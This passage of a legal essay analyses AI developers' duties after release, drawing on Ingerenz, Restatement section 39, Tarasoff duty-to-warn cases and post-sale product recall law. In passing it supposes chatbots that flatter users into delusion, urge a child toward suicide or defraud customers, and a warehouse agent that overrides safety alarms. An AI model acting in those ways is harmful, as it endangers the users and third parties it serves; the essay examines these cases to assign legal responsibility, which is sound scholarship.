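But a developer is in a different position from Evans, who was in the room and could see that Carly was very ill. The developer may have only a few alarming messages among millions. The court was also more hesitant about whether strangers have a duty to get help. In an earlier case, two drug dealers had left a young woman unconscious after she took their heroin, and she died. The Court of Appeal quashed their manslaughter convictions in 1998 because the judge hadn't explained the issue to the jury properly. The appeal court thought that dealers might have a duty to get help, but in *Evans* the judges wondered whether this was still right after *Kennedy*. Most developers are more like the dealers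 than like a half-sister, although a chatbot may have talked to its user every day for months.

### Does the earlier conduct have to be wrong?

German criminal lawyers use the term *Ingerenz* for the idea that dangerous conduct can create a duty to act. Under section 13 of the German Criminal Code, people who fail to prevent a harm can be guilty of causing it only if they were legally answerable for preventing it. The section doesn't list who is answerable, but courts generally include people who created the danger. Fischer, in *Die Garantenstellung aus Ingerenz*, calls this ground especially disputed.

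In a teaching case from the Universität Tübingen (2024), C steals a bottle of wine from A in a wood on a cold winter evening. A trips C to get it back, and C breaks a leg. A takes the bottle and leaves C lying there, accepting that C may die, and C freezes to death. A is guilty of killing C if tripping him created a duty to save him, and otherwise only of failing to help in an emergency.

Another teaching sheet, from the Universität Tübingen (2025), lists dangerous earlier conduct as a source of the duty only where that conduct itself breached a duty. On this view, A might escape the more serious charge if he was entitled to trip a thief. A developer that took every reasonable precaution when testing its system might escape as well, although under English law an accident is enough to create the duty.

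*Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt*, a set of lecture slides by Hefendehl, sets out the main objection to the doctrine. If any earlier behaviour could create a duty to act, people couldn't predict what would make them criminals, and the German constitution requires criminal law to be predictable. The usual reply is that courts have worked out fairly clear conditions for when the duty arises, and that the one-year maximum sentence for failing to help is too short for someone who lets his own victim die.

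How strict the German rule is for developers depends on what counts as a breach. *Die Garantenstellung aus Ingerenz* (2022) argues that courts shouldn't judge the earlier conduct only by what the person could have known at the time. A release that looked safe but was in fact dangerous might then count, which would bring German law closer to *Miller*. (Germany's best-known decision on a company's duty to recall its products, about a leather spray, raised the same question.)

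### The American rule on continuing risks

The closest American equivalent is section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. The Restatements are summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and they are not binding until a court adopts them. Nora Freeman Engstrom goes through the rule with examples in a 2025 review for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend one another's work. Section 39 is a single sentence with five parts.

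- "When an actor's prior conduct": the duty depends on something the person did earlier. For a developer, this would be the release.
- "even though not tortious": the earlier conduct needn't have been careless or wrongful in any other way. In the 1970s many doctors fitted patients with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before anyone had discovered how dangerous it was. They did nothing wrong that day, but they had to warn their patients once the danger came to light.
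- "creates a continuing risk of physical harm": a car that stalls in the road endangers other drivers for as long as it stays there, so its driver has to do something about it. A chatbot that only upsets or defrauds people is outside the rule.
- "of a type characteristic of the conduct": the harm must be of a kind that such conduct tends to cause. If Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game, and Mike is so distracted by his team's defeat that he falls down the stairs, Bill has no duty under this rule to help him. Taking people to basketball games doesn't characteristically make them fall.
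- "reasonable care to prevent or minimize the harm": the duty doesn't guarantee that the claimant will win. On some roads, the most sensible thing the driver of a stalled car can do is stay put.

Encouraging delusions is a characteristic risk of a chatbot that flatters its users, but it is less clear whether a bombing is one of a general-purpose assistant. A claimant would probably describe the risk as "helping people to do dangerous things", and the developer would describe it much more narrowly.

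An example in the original 1934 Restatement, which Engstrom retells, is closer to the developer's situation than the examples of the doctor and the stalled car. On Friday afternoon Mel lends his car to a neighbour, reasonably believing it is in good repair. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish. Mel doesn't warn the neighbour, and on Saturday the brakes fail and the neighbour is hurt. Mel can be liable although he did nothing wrong when he lent the car. Like a developer whose model is running on a customer's computers, he no longer has the dangerous thing, but he knows who does and could easily warn them.

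### An accepted rule that courts seldom use

According to the Jotwell review, the law professor Jonathan Cardi and two co-authors found that 32 American jurisdictions have adopted the continuing-risk rule, but only Texas and West Virginia cite it often. In all the others, fewer than ten cases have relied on it. They also found many cases in which the rule would clearly have created a duty but nobody mentioned it, even though the lawyers argued about duty at length. The simplest explanation is that many lawyers don't know about the rule. Judges don't apply a rule that lawyers don't raise, so the next lawyer is even less likely to come across it. Someone suing an AI developer could therefore have a good argument in most of the country but few decisions to cite for it.

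In some states the argument would be much harder to make. In *Quiroz v. Alcoa*, the Arizona Supreme Court considered the death of Ernest Quiroz from mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos. His father had worked at a metal plant from 1948 to 1983, and the family said he had brought asbestos fibres home on his clothes while Ernest was growing up. In 2018 the court held that the employer owed Ernest no duty of care. It also rejected the Third Restatement's whole approach to duty, under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. In Arizona the claimant must instead point to a recognised relationship, such as a contract, or to a public policy, which the court looks for mainly in statutes. Whether the harm was foreseeable does not affect whether there was a duty.

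A paying user of a chatbot could cite a contract as the basis for a duty, but a stranger attacked by a user might have no basis to cite, however many warnings the developer had received. Arizona courts still use parts of the Restatements that fit their own law, so the older rule that covers Mel might survive there. Delaware's Supreme Court had already declined in 2009 to adopt any part of the new Restatement (Schwartz and Appel, 2011, *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties under the Third Restatement*).

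### Is this just ordinary negligence?

Some scholars think the continuing-risk rule needs no special place in the law. In *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, Abraham and Kendrick (2019) imagine a pedestrian stepping in front of a car. The driver has to brake, but a bystander who sees it has no duty to do anything. Lawyers would call a bystander's duty "affirmative" because it would require action. But the driver also has to act, and nobody calls braking a rescue. Lawyers also call a landlord's duty to provide decent locks affirmative, even though the landlord is taking precautions against a foreseeable danger, as any careful driver does. Abraham and Kendrick conclude that the category confuses people and that most of the cases in it are ordinary negligence.

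This argument leaves in place the rule that bystanders have no legal duty to rescue. If it is right, someone suing a developer wouldn't need an exception to that rule, because a company that has put a dangerous system into people's hands is like a driver who has caused an accident, not a bystander.

Schwartz and Appel, two lawyers at a firm known for defending companies, worry that the new Restatement blurs the traditional limits on duties to act. They warn that two sections of its chapter on these duties could greatly expand liability, and they want courts to keep clear rules so that people know in advance what they can be sued for. But they describe section 39 as familiar law that combines two sections of the previous Restatement. They accept that it overlaps with the ordinary duty of care but think it is still useful when a person's earlier conduct is no longer creating the risk. For example,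 a driver who has hit another car must prevent further harm to the other driver, whoever was to blame for the collision.

The wish for clear rules, though reasonable, is a weak argument against applying this one to developers. A company that knows its own product is injuring people can hardly say that a duty to act surprised it. For a hosted system, Abraham and Kendrick's view seems right, since the company is still operating the system. Section 39 is more useful against a developer that has stopped supplying the system. In both cases, much of the argument would then be about breach, meaning whether the developer did enough.

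### How a court would decide whether the developer did enough

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Under the formula, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause. A developer's estimate of that probability changes as reports come in, so leaving a system running can become careless even if it was reasonable a few months earlier.

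Suppose a developer hosts an agent that controls the heating and cooling in 20,000 warehouses. All the figures here are invented. A serious failure costs $500,000 on average, mostly in fire damage. Suspending the agent costs $3 million a week, including what customers lose by going back to their old thermostats. Before launch, careful testing suggests that each warehouse has a 1 in 200,000 chance of a serious failure in any week. Across all the warehouses, that makes an expected 0.1 failures and $50,000 of harm a week.

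In the sixth week there are two failures. If the launch estimate were right, a week with two or more failures would happen only about once in four years, so the developer should suspect that the estimate is wrong, though this could be bad luck. If it now expects two failures a week, the expected harm is $1 million, which is still less than the cost of suspension. But both fires started after the agent had overridden a temperature alarm. Removing its ability to override these alarms would cost $200,000 a week and prevent an estimated 80 per cent of the failures.

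The developer makes this change. In the ninth week, a different fault still causes eight failures, and nobody knows how to fix it without turning the agent off.

| When (invented figures) | Expected harm per week | Step | Harm prevented per week | Cost of the step per week | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | $50,000 | Suspend the agent | $50,000 | $3 million | No |
| Week 6 | $1 million | Suspend the agent | $1 million | $3 million | No |
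| Week 6 | $1 million | Stop it overriding alarms | $800,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Week 9 | $4 million | Suspend the agent | $4 million | $3 million | Yes |

The developer did nothing wrong by launching the agent, but leaving it running after the ninth week would be careless. Doing nothing in the sixth week on the ground that suspension was too expensive would also have been careless, because the developer had a cheaper option.

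A developer does not always need to wait for accidents before suspending an agent. If a single report showed a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of a disaster costing $10 billion, the expected harm would be $10 million a week, and the developer should suspend the agent.

In practice, jurors don't usually do calculations, and many people object to setting a price on a life. The developer also supplies most of the figures, so it may exaggerate the cost of a suspension, and it will receive few reports of harm if it makes reporting difficult. A court can partly address this by asking what the developer ought to have known as well as what it knew.

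### What counts as reasonable for an AI developer

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) works out what the reasonable person standard would require of people who build AI systems. Ignorance of a commonly used technique wouldn't excuse them, but they wouldn't have to adopt cutting-edge research. Following industry practice wouldn't be enough if the whole industry was too careless.

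Choi doubts that this standard suits AI, because experts disagree so much about good practice. Courts instead judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, and accept established minority approaches. Choi thinks this might suit AI developers better. Experts would have to explain the industry's customs in court, and courts could still reject practices that are obviously unacceptable.

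Industry custom is a more attractive standard for judging how a company trains a model than for judging how it responds when the model hurts people. Doctors have had a long time to develop their customs, but AI companies have been handling reports of injuries for only a few years. If most of them responded slowly, a standard based on custom would excuse them all. A jury also needs much less expertise to judge whether three weeks was too long to leave a warning unread than to judge the design of a neural network.

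Ramakrishnan prefers ordinary negligence, partly because it takes account of a model's benefits to people other than its developer and customers. Making developers pay for every injury might lead them to withhold useful systems. But Ramakrishnan sees two gaps in negligence law, one of which is that it offers little protection against purely financial or emotional harm. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot has sexual conversations with a child and causes severe distress, the victim may have no claim in negligence even if the developer was careless. Section 39 wouldn't help either, since it covers only physical harm. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to actions by AI agents that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

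Proving carelessness can also be expensive. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by urging a child to commit suicide, the jury should be allowed to find the developer careless without further evidence. This would help less with claims that the developer failed to intervene than with claims of careless release, because one terrible conversation doesn't show that the developer had been warned about earlier ones. To show that, the claimant would still need the company's records.

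### Where a fire or an implant is a poor comparison

The judges in *Miller* had no benefits to weigh against putting out the fire, because a burning mattress helps nobody. A chatbot that harms a few users, however, may be helping millions of others. *Miller* is therefore a good precedent for requiring a developer to respond, but it is almost no help in deciding whether the developer should issue a warning or withdraw the system completely.

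Miller also saw the fire himself, but in a large company, the person who reads a complaint may be unable to change the model, and the engineers who could change it may never hear about the complaint. Courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, but saying that a company knew of a pattern would be harsh if twenty employees had each seen one message. A fairer question would be whether the company had a sensible way of putting those messages together. This is why the "ought to know" standard in *Evans* matters more for companies than Lord Diplock's test, which depends on when the defendant became aware of the danger.

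The Dalkon Shield is a better comparison for a danger that comes to light slowly, and it suits a hosted system with registered users quite well, but it suits open weights badly. A doctor has a list of patients, all of whom want to avoid being hurt, while a developer usually has no list of the people who downloaded its model, and some of them may want the capability that makes it dangerous. If the developer publicly warns that a model is unusually good at designing weapons, criminals could learn which one to download, so it might do better to warn governments and the sites that host the files first. If other people have retrained the model, it may also behave quite differently from the original, and Choi thinks the developer then has a stronger argument that the harm was unforeseeable.

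The largest difference is that a fire or an implant does its damage without anyone else deciding to do harm. *Evans* extends the duty to a case where someone else chose to take the heroin, but that person was also the one who died. When a user attacks a stranger, the developer would have to protect one person from another. Choi notes that the common law normally imposes no duty to do this, except on people who have somebody in their custody or who actively made the danger worse. A developer whose model helped to plan the attack might come under the second exception. If the user merely told the chatbot what he was going to do, the claimant would have to argue that the developer resembles a therapist. California's Supreme Court recognised in *Tarasoff* in 1976 that therapists have a duty to protect a patient's intended victim.

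## Court decisions on warning about dangerous people

The therapists in *Tarasoff* had heard about their patient's plans but hadn't made him any more dangerous. A developer is in a similar position when a user tells its chatbot about a planned attack and the chatbot doesn't help. The rule on continuing risks covers neither the therapists nor the developer, so a claim against the developer would need a different basis.

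### Special relationships

Courts seldom hold one person liable for another's crime, partly because the criminal chose to commit it and partly because most people have little power over what others do. In the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), Justice Tobriner called this rule against liability morally questionable and said it survived because of the same practical difficulties that keep courts from holding bystanders liable for not attempting a rescue. Courts have therefore kept the rule but made exceptions for people in a "special relationship".

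A duty to warn or protect can arise from a relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. Courts have let people sue parents who didn't tell a babysitter that their child was violent, and doctors who didn't tell a patient's family that his disease was contagious. In 2018 California's Supreme Court held that universities must protect their students from foreseeable violence in the classroom. Since courts keep extending the duty to new relationships, asking them to extend it to AI companies isn't far-fetched.

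### What happened to Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a hospital of the University of California at Berkeley. According to the lawsuit, he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should go into hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help.

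Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tatiana. The head of the psychiatry department then asked the police to return Moore's letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered them not to have Poddar confined. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and he killed her on October 27, shortly after her return.

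Her parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. The court first ruled that therapists had a duty to warn people in danger from their patients. It then heard the case again and in 1976 replaced this with a broader duty to protect them. The duty arises when a therapist concludes that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have concluded this by the standards of the profession. The therapist must then use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning her or telling the police. The court decided only that the parents could sue Moore and his colleagues for not warning Tatiana, without finding that they had been careless.

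The therapists' side objected that psychiatrists can't reliably predict violence. The court replied that a therapist needs only ordinary professional skill, and that these therapists had predicted the killing. It accepted that some warnings would be unnecessary, but thought the lives that warnings might save justified this. The other main objection was that patients wouldn't speak openly if therapists might repeat what they said. The court answered that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," but it also told therapists not to report threats routinely and to reveal no more than necessary.

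Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had predicted the killing. He would have imposed no duty on a therapist who should have predicted one but did not. Justice Clark, dissenting, thought the decision would scare dangerous people away from treatment and so lead to more violence.

### How other courts and legislatures changed the duty

California's legislature wrote a limited version of the duty into statute in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the state's Civil Code, which FindLaw reproduces, nobody can sue a therapist for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence unless the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists therefore can't be held liable for missing the signs in a patient who never makes a threat, much as Mosk wanted.

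The statute's wording left therapists unsure whether they had to warn people or only to protect them. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that since 2013 the duty has been only to protect. A therapist who warns both the victim and the police gets immunity. A therapist who thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous may do something else, and is liable only if that choice was careless.

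Most other states have adopted some version of the duty, but counts vary. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, cite a 2012 review that found a mandatory duty in 33 states, permission to warn in 11 and no guidance in 6. A 2002 review found 27, 9 and 13. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, gives 29, 17 and 4. The 2002 and 2012 figures differ because the reviews classified states such as Alabama and Georgia differently. Courts there had said only that they would be prepared to follow *Tarasoff* in a suitable case.

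In a permissive state, therapists may break a patient's confidence to give a warning but don't have to. Where the law gives no guidance, therapists risk a lawsuit from the patient if they give a warning and from a victim if they don't. One psychiatrist was liable for breach of confidentiality after giving a *Tarasoff* warning, according to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*.

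States also disagree about threats against no particular person. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a juvenile offender called James had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if he were released. The county sent him home to his mother on temporary leave without telling her, the police or the neighbours about the threat. Within 24 hours he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because James hadn't threatened an identifiable victim. The majority thought that if officials warned whole neighbourhoods about every such offender, people would stop paying attention.

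Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He argued that people still have a duty to act when there is no known victim, although this affects what they can reasonably be expected to do. James's mother could have kept him away from small children if she had known about the threat. This seems the better view, since the neighbourhood's children were in real danger even though no particular child was known to be the target.

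A federal court in Colorado heard a case against the psychiatrist of John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981. *The Duty to Warn and the Liability of Mental Health Care Providers* reports that the court took a narrower view of the duty to warn, finding that it did not arise without specific threats against identifiable victims.

Washington State's rule is closer to Tobriner's. Jan DeMeerleer had been a psychiatrist's outpatient for nine years and had talked about suicide and killing, but he never named a target. In July 2010 he killed his former partner, Rebecca Schiering, and her nine-year-old son, tried to kill another of her sons, and then took his own life. In 2016 the Washington Supreme Court held in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* that the psychiatrist owed reasonable care to anyone his patient might foreseeably endanger, and left a jury to decide whether the family were foreseeable victims.

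If courts extended these rules to developers, a user who tells a chatbot that he hates everyone and wants to shoot people might trigger a duty in Washington but not in California. A threat against a named school could trigger a duty in both states, because under *Thompson* the duty can extend to an identifiable group that someone can effectively warn.

### Lior's case for including AI companies

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and can act on it may have a duty to do so, and that AI companies are increasingly in this position. People tell chatbots about their violent thoughts, and most companies already have systems that flag such conversations. Lior thinks a duty to warn is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because therapists must break a strict promise of confidentiality to warn anyone,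 while AI companies operate under much weaker rules.

The proposal could also help plaintiffs in practice. A court could ask, as in an ordinary negligence case, whether the company did enough with what it knew, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or how its neural network went wrong.

Lior proposes a narrow duty that would apply only after an automated system has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case, and that would start with the most serious and credible threats. The Tumbler Ridge shooting case fits this description, since OpenAI's staff had reviewed the user's flagged conversations and discussed whether to tell the police.

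### Is a user enough like a patient?

In *Tarasoff*, the campus police knew about Poddar's threat to kill Tatiana Tarasoff and had taken him into custody. The California Supreme Court still held that they had no duty to warn her, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. A moderator who reads a few flagged messages from a stranger seems more like one of those officers than like Moore, the psychologist who was treating Poddar.

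The Washington Supreme Court looks for a relationship that is "definite, established, and continuing", and someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for six months arguably has such a relationship with the company that runs it. The court also said that a person's duty to control someone matches the control they actually have. A company can't commit a user to hospital, but it can read the user's messages, close the account and make a phone call.

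Users don't go to a general-purpose chatbot for treatment, and nobody at the company has agreed to assess them. The argument that a developer has a special relationship with its users is strongest for companion apps and other products that invite people to talk about their troubles, and weak for somebody who asked two questions without logging in. A developer whose model runs inside another firm's product may have a relationship only with that firm, and a developer that releases open weights usually has none with the people who download them.

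Banning a user shouldn't end a company's duty to warn. Poddar had stopped seeing his therapist two months before the murder, according to Johnson and colleagues, and DeMeerleer had last seen his psychiatrist about three months before he killed. It would be perverse if a company could escape the duty by closing the account of the person it was worried about.

### Can the company tell who is dangerous?

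Clark's dissent in *Tarasoff* cites a study of 989 patients whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. After a court decision led officials to move them to ordinary hospitals anyway, only seven did or threatened anything within a year that was serious enough to send them back. (Over half agreed to stay in hospital as voluntary patients, so the study doesn't show how they would all have behaved at liberty.)

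Unlike most therapists, a company's reviewers have the user's exact words. But they can't see the user's face, and they don't belong to a profession with agreed standards for judging threats. Johnson and colleagues report that specialists advise therapists to consider whether a patient is capable of carrying out a threat, for example whether he has been violent before, but a company will seldom know this about a user.

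When few people are dangerous, even an accurate test can flag mostly harmless people. In *Thompson*, the California Supreme Court quoted a law student's example in which one person in a thousand will kill. Among 100,000 people, a test that is 95 per cent accurate would pick out 95 future killers and 4,995 harmless people. Attackers are presumably much rarer than one in a thousand among a chatbot's users.

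Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million users and that 100 of them will attack somebody in the coming year. A filter flags 90 per cent of the attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which comes to 90 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people. If the company reported everyone it flagged, the police would receive reports on about 1,100 harmless people for each attacker.

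Now suppose that employees read every flagged conversation before the company reports anyone, and they report 80 per cent of the attackers and 1 per cent of the harmless people. The company would then report 72 attackers and 1,000 harmless people, or about 14 harmless people for each attacker. If each conversation took ten minutes to read, nine or ten full-time employees could do the work, which a company of this size could easily afford.

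The company could also set a higher threshold for the filter, so that it flags only 60 per cent of attackers and 0.01 per cent of everyone else.

| Policy (invented figures) | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Harmless people reported | Harmless people per attacker reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every flag | 90 | 10 | 100,000 | 1,111 |
| Higher threshold, no review | 60 | 40 | 10,000 | 167 |
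| Human review | 72 | 28 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Higher threshold and human review | 48 | 52 | 100 | 2 |

The last policy has the best ratio, but it isn't obviously the best policy. Compared with human review alone, it spares 900 harmless people and misses 24 more attackers, or about 38 people spared for each extra attacker missed. If a report leads to a tactful phone call from a police officer, 38 unnecessary calls seem justified by the chance to stop an attack. If it leads to armed officers breaking down a door, the justification is less clear. Tobriner made a similar point in *Thompson* when he objected that the student's example was about locking people up, not warning anyone.

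The real ratios could be much worse. If only 10 of the users were attackers, human review without the higher threshold would still lead to reports on about 139 harmless people for each attacker reported. Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the filter, since realistic fiction can fool both. So the numbers support Lior's insistence on human review, but they don't show that any particular company's reviewers are good enough.

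### Whom to warn

In *Tarasoff*, Poddar did not name his victim, as the opinion makes clear. Lior says he did, and contrasts the case with the many violent chatbot conversations that don't identify a target. The court said that therapists may not have to question a patient or investigate to identify the intended victim, but that "a moment's reflection" will sometimes reveal who it is. A developer's staff could be expected to make the same modest effort. If a user mentions his ex-wife and the shop where she works, the staff know enough for somebody to find her.

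The police are usually the best people to tell, because the company may not know where the user lives and a potential victim might take its message for a scam. But telling the police doesn't guarantee safety, since they knew about Poddar and released him. The majority in *Thompson* thought that warning the police would ordinarily be useless because they have no legal duty to act on a warning, but that's too pessimistic for a specific threat, which officers can investigate even without a duty to do so. When the user is a child, a parent may be able to do more than the police, as James's mother might have done.

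### Would the duty reward companies for not looking?

If companies have a duty to act only once they know of a danger, they have a reason to monitor less. But Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness because the risk of serious harm is now so well known.

That may be too hopeful, because Lior's own trigger makes the problem worse. If the duty requires both an automated flag and a human review, a company can escape it by running the filter without hiring anyone to review the results. It would be better to start the duty at the flag and require a review within a reasonable time, although a company could still switch off the filter.

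*Tarasoff* covered therapists who should have recognised a danger as well as those who did. But therapists already see their patients and have professional standards to meet. A court would have to decide how closely an AI company should have been watching its users before it could say what the company should have recognised. Lange's proposed duty to find out about harm would fill this gap, but it would reduce users' privacy.

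### Privacy and free expression

A therapist has a limited number of patients, while an AI company may hold the secrets of hundreds of millions of people, including their medical and legal worries. Lior warns that an overly broad duty could encourage companies to spy on users and let governments collect what they find. In the United States, it might also violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. A law that made companies search conversations on behalf of the police would be more open to this objection than one that only made them act on what they had already found. The second kind of law, however, gives companies a reason not to look.

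Lior's main reply is that companies could keep conversations closed to their staff unless a filter flags them. Staff would then not see most users' conversations, though the filter would still scan them. Following the advice in *Tarasoff* to reveal as little as possible would also help. A company could give the police the threatening messages and the user's contact details, but withhold six months of confessions about his marriage.

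Lior's argument that weak privacy rules make a duty to warn easier to justify is less convincing. Weak rules make a warning less likely to break the law. But people may care as much about the privacy of what they tell a chatbot as about what they tell a therapist, and the lack of a law protecting it doesn't show that they're wrong to. This part of the argument would also no longer hold if legislators passed a strong privacy law for chatbots.

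Users might also censor themselves. Novelists write murder scenes, and angry people say things they don't mean. Someone with unwanted violent thoughts may want to ask whether such thoughts are normal. A duty limited to serious threats wouldn't cover any of these people, but they can't be sure a tired reviewer will see the difference, so some will keep quiet. Companies could reduce this fear by publishing clear examples of what they would and wouldn't report, although would-be attackers would also learn from them what not to type.

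Some evidence suggests that a duty to warn can backfire as Clark predicted. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used differences in when and how states adopted their laws to estimate the effect of mandatory duties to warn, and found that they raised the homicide rate by 5 per cent. The suggested explanation is that patients avoid treatment that would have prevented violence. This effect is surprisingly large for a rule that concerns only people who might see a therapist, so a single study should not be relied on.

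It's also unclear whether the finding carries over to chatbots. A man who gives up therapy loses a treatment that might have calmed him. If he stops talking to a chatbot, he might lose some comfort, but he might also lose a source of encouragement. But he could switch to an open-weight model on his own computer, where no company would see his threats.

### When the user is the one in danger

Unlike Tatiana Tarasoff, a suicidal user already knows about the danger, so there is no point in warning them. The company has to decide whether to tell somebody else, perhaps against the user's wishes.

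The legal relationship is simpler when the person at risk is the user, because the company already deals directly with the person it would have to protect. The *Tarasoff* opinion notes that a hospital must take reasonable care if it has reason to think a patient may harm himself. A 2013 New York law goes further by requiring mental health professionals to report patients who may endanger themselves or others, according to NCSL, an organisation of US state legislatures, and it protects professionals who decide in good faith not to report. If the chatbot itself is encouraging the suicide, the ordinary duty of care applies without relying on *Tarasoff*.

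Lior suggests that users, including adults, might name an emergency contact when they start using a chatbot. This would solve much of the problem of consent, because the user would have chosen the person while well. It would need safeguards, because people fall out with their contacts, and a contact might be the abusive partner who is driving the user to despair. For a child, the obvious contact is a parent, but a company should be able to tell somebody else if the child is afraid of going home.

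A company can often help a suicidal user without telling anyone else. It can stop the chatbot from discussing methods, give the number of a crisis line or offer to connect the user to a trained person. These steps do very little harm to a user who was never in danger, so a company can take them on much weaker evidence than it would need to call the police. An unexpected visit from officers can frighten or humiliate someone in a crisis, so a company should call the police only when death seems close and nothing gentler is likely to work.

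It also makes sense to talk to the user first if there is time. Johnson and colleagues cite research on threats to others in which therapists reported that warnings they had discussed with the patient beforehand helped their relationship or didn't affect it, while warnings they hadn't discussed damaged it. A company could tell a user that it is worried and ask whom he would like it to call.

Users who seem to be a danger only to themselves may also be a danger to other people. At his last appointment, DeMeerleer said that he sometimes had thoughts of suicide but wouldn't act on them, and his psychiatrist didn't question him further. An expert for the victims' family said that suicidal patients often reveal thoughts of killing others when asked more questions.

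## Product law on warnings, updates and recalls

A manufacturer usually bears more responsibility than a therapist, because it made and sold the dangerous product. But judges in product cases have traditionally asked whether a product was safe when the maker sold it, which makes anything the maker learned later seem irrelevant. Cases about brakes, golf cars and leather spray have gradually changed that. Many American courts now require a maker to warn people about a danger it discovers after the sale, though they seldom require it to recall the product. Requiring only a warning is unsatisfactory for AI, because some of the people who would receive it can't act on it and others don't want to.

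### A Buick and a press brake

Soon after General Motors introduced its 1953 Buicks, garages began to see cars whose power brakes had suddenly failed. A seal in the brake cylinder hardened with time and cold, and the brake fluid escaped. The company redesigned the unit and made nearly 8,000 repair kits available to dealers in the last three months of 1953. Dealers had instructions to fit the kits free whenever an affected car came in, but nobody told the owners. Clifford Wentworth, the assistant service manager at one dealership, testified that Buick wouldn't let him write to them and that "it was a hush thing." Buick's general service manager said that contacting owners was the dealers' job, and that the company didn't know who all the owners were.

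In January 1954 a customer's brakes failed, and he managed to drive the car to Wentworth's garage. Wentworth knew the brakes had failed but forgot, and when he got in to move the car he hit a mechanic, Robert Comstock, who lost a leg. The trial judge held that Wentworth's carelessness broke the causal link between General Motors and the accident.

In *Comstock v. General Motors Corp* (1959), the Michigan Supreme Court held that even if General Motors had designed and tested the brakes with care, it had to warn owners promptly once it learned that the brakes were dangerous. The court also said the company could have foreseen that somebody would mishandle a car without brakes. General Motors argued that a warning would have made no difference because the customer already knew his brakes had failed. The court answered that an earlier warning would probably have got the brakes repaired before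 they failed.

A developer that tells its business customers about a fault, but not the people who use those customers' products, is doing roughly what General Motors did. Silently repairing a hosted model is less objectionable because the repair reaches every user at once, whereas General Motors repaired only the cars that happened to come in.

The same court, the Michigan Supreme Court, was much less demanding in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (1995). Michael Gregory, a sheet metal worker, crushed his thumb in 1986 in a press brake, a machine for bending metal. Cincinnati Incorporated had built the machine in 1964 without certain safety guards. The trial judge told the jury that a maker who learns of a design defect after the sale must take reasonable steps to correct it, and the jury awarded Gregory $1 million. The Supreme Court's majority held that Cincinnati had no duty to repair or recall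 the machine, and ordered a new trial.

The majority thought such a duty would add nothing useful. If Cincinnati knew or should have known in 1964 that the design was too dangerous, Gregory could win on that ground alone, and evidence about the next 22 years would only confuse the jury. If the design was reasonable in 1964, the company had no original failure to put right. The judges also thought legislators and government agencies were better placed to weigh the cost of finding and refitting old machines. They feared that companies would develop fewer new designs if each improvement obliged them to refit everything they had sold.

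This reasoning doesn't cover a fault that nobody could have found before the sale, because the victim can't win a claim over the original design and the fault goes on hurting people. The brakes in *Comstock* may have had such a fault, and the majority in *Gregory* expressly left open whether one might create a duty to repair. Many of the faults that developers discover after release are probably of this kind.

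The majority also noted that other courts had required repairs where the maker had taken on the job or had a "special, controlling relationship" with the owner. In one of these cases, a helicopter company had set out to replace an old type of tail rotor, and its authorised service station had had possession of the helicopter. The majority found that Cincinnati's two service calls in twenty years and roughly thirty mailings were not enough to create such a duty. A developer that runs a model on its own servers controls it much more closely than the helicopter company controlled its customers' aircraft.

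### When American sellers must warn or recall

In 1998 the American Law Institute published separate rules on warnings and recalls in the part of the Third Restatement that deals with products. Section 10, which the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) sets out, makes a seller liable for harm if it gave no warning after the sale and a reasonable person in its position would have given one. A reasonable person would do so if four conditions hold:

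1. The product is seriously dangerous to people or property, and the seller knows this or "reasonably should know" it.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving a warning.

Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack in 2006. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron, the maker, to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently didn't pass the information on within the company. The judge predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would accept section 10 and allowed Jenks's claim to go ahead, without deciding that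 Textron was liable. A complaint about a chatbot could easily go no further than a developer's legal department, but that would be a poor excuse because section 10 also covers risks a company "reasonably should know" about.

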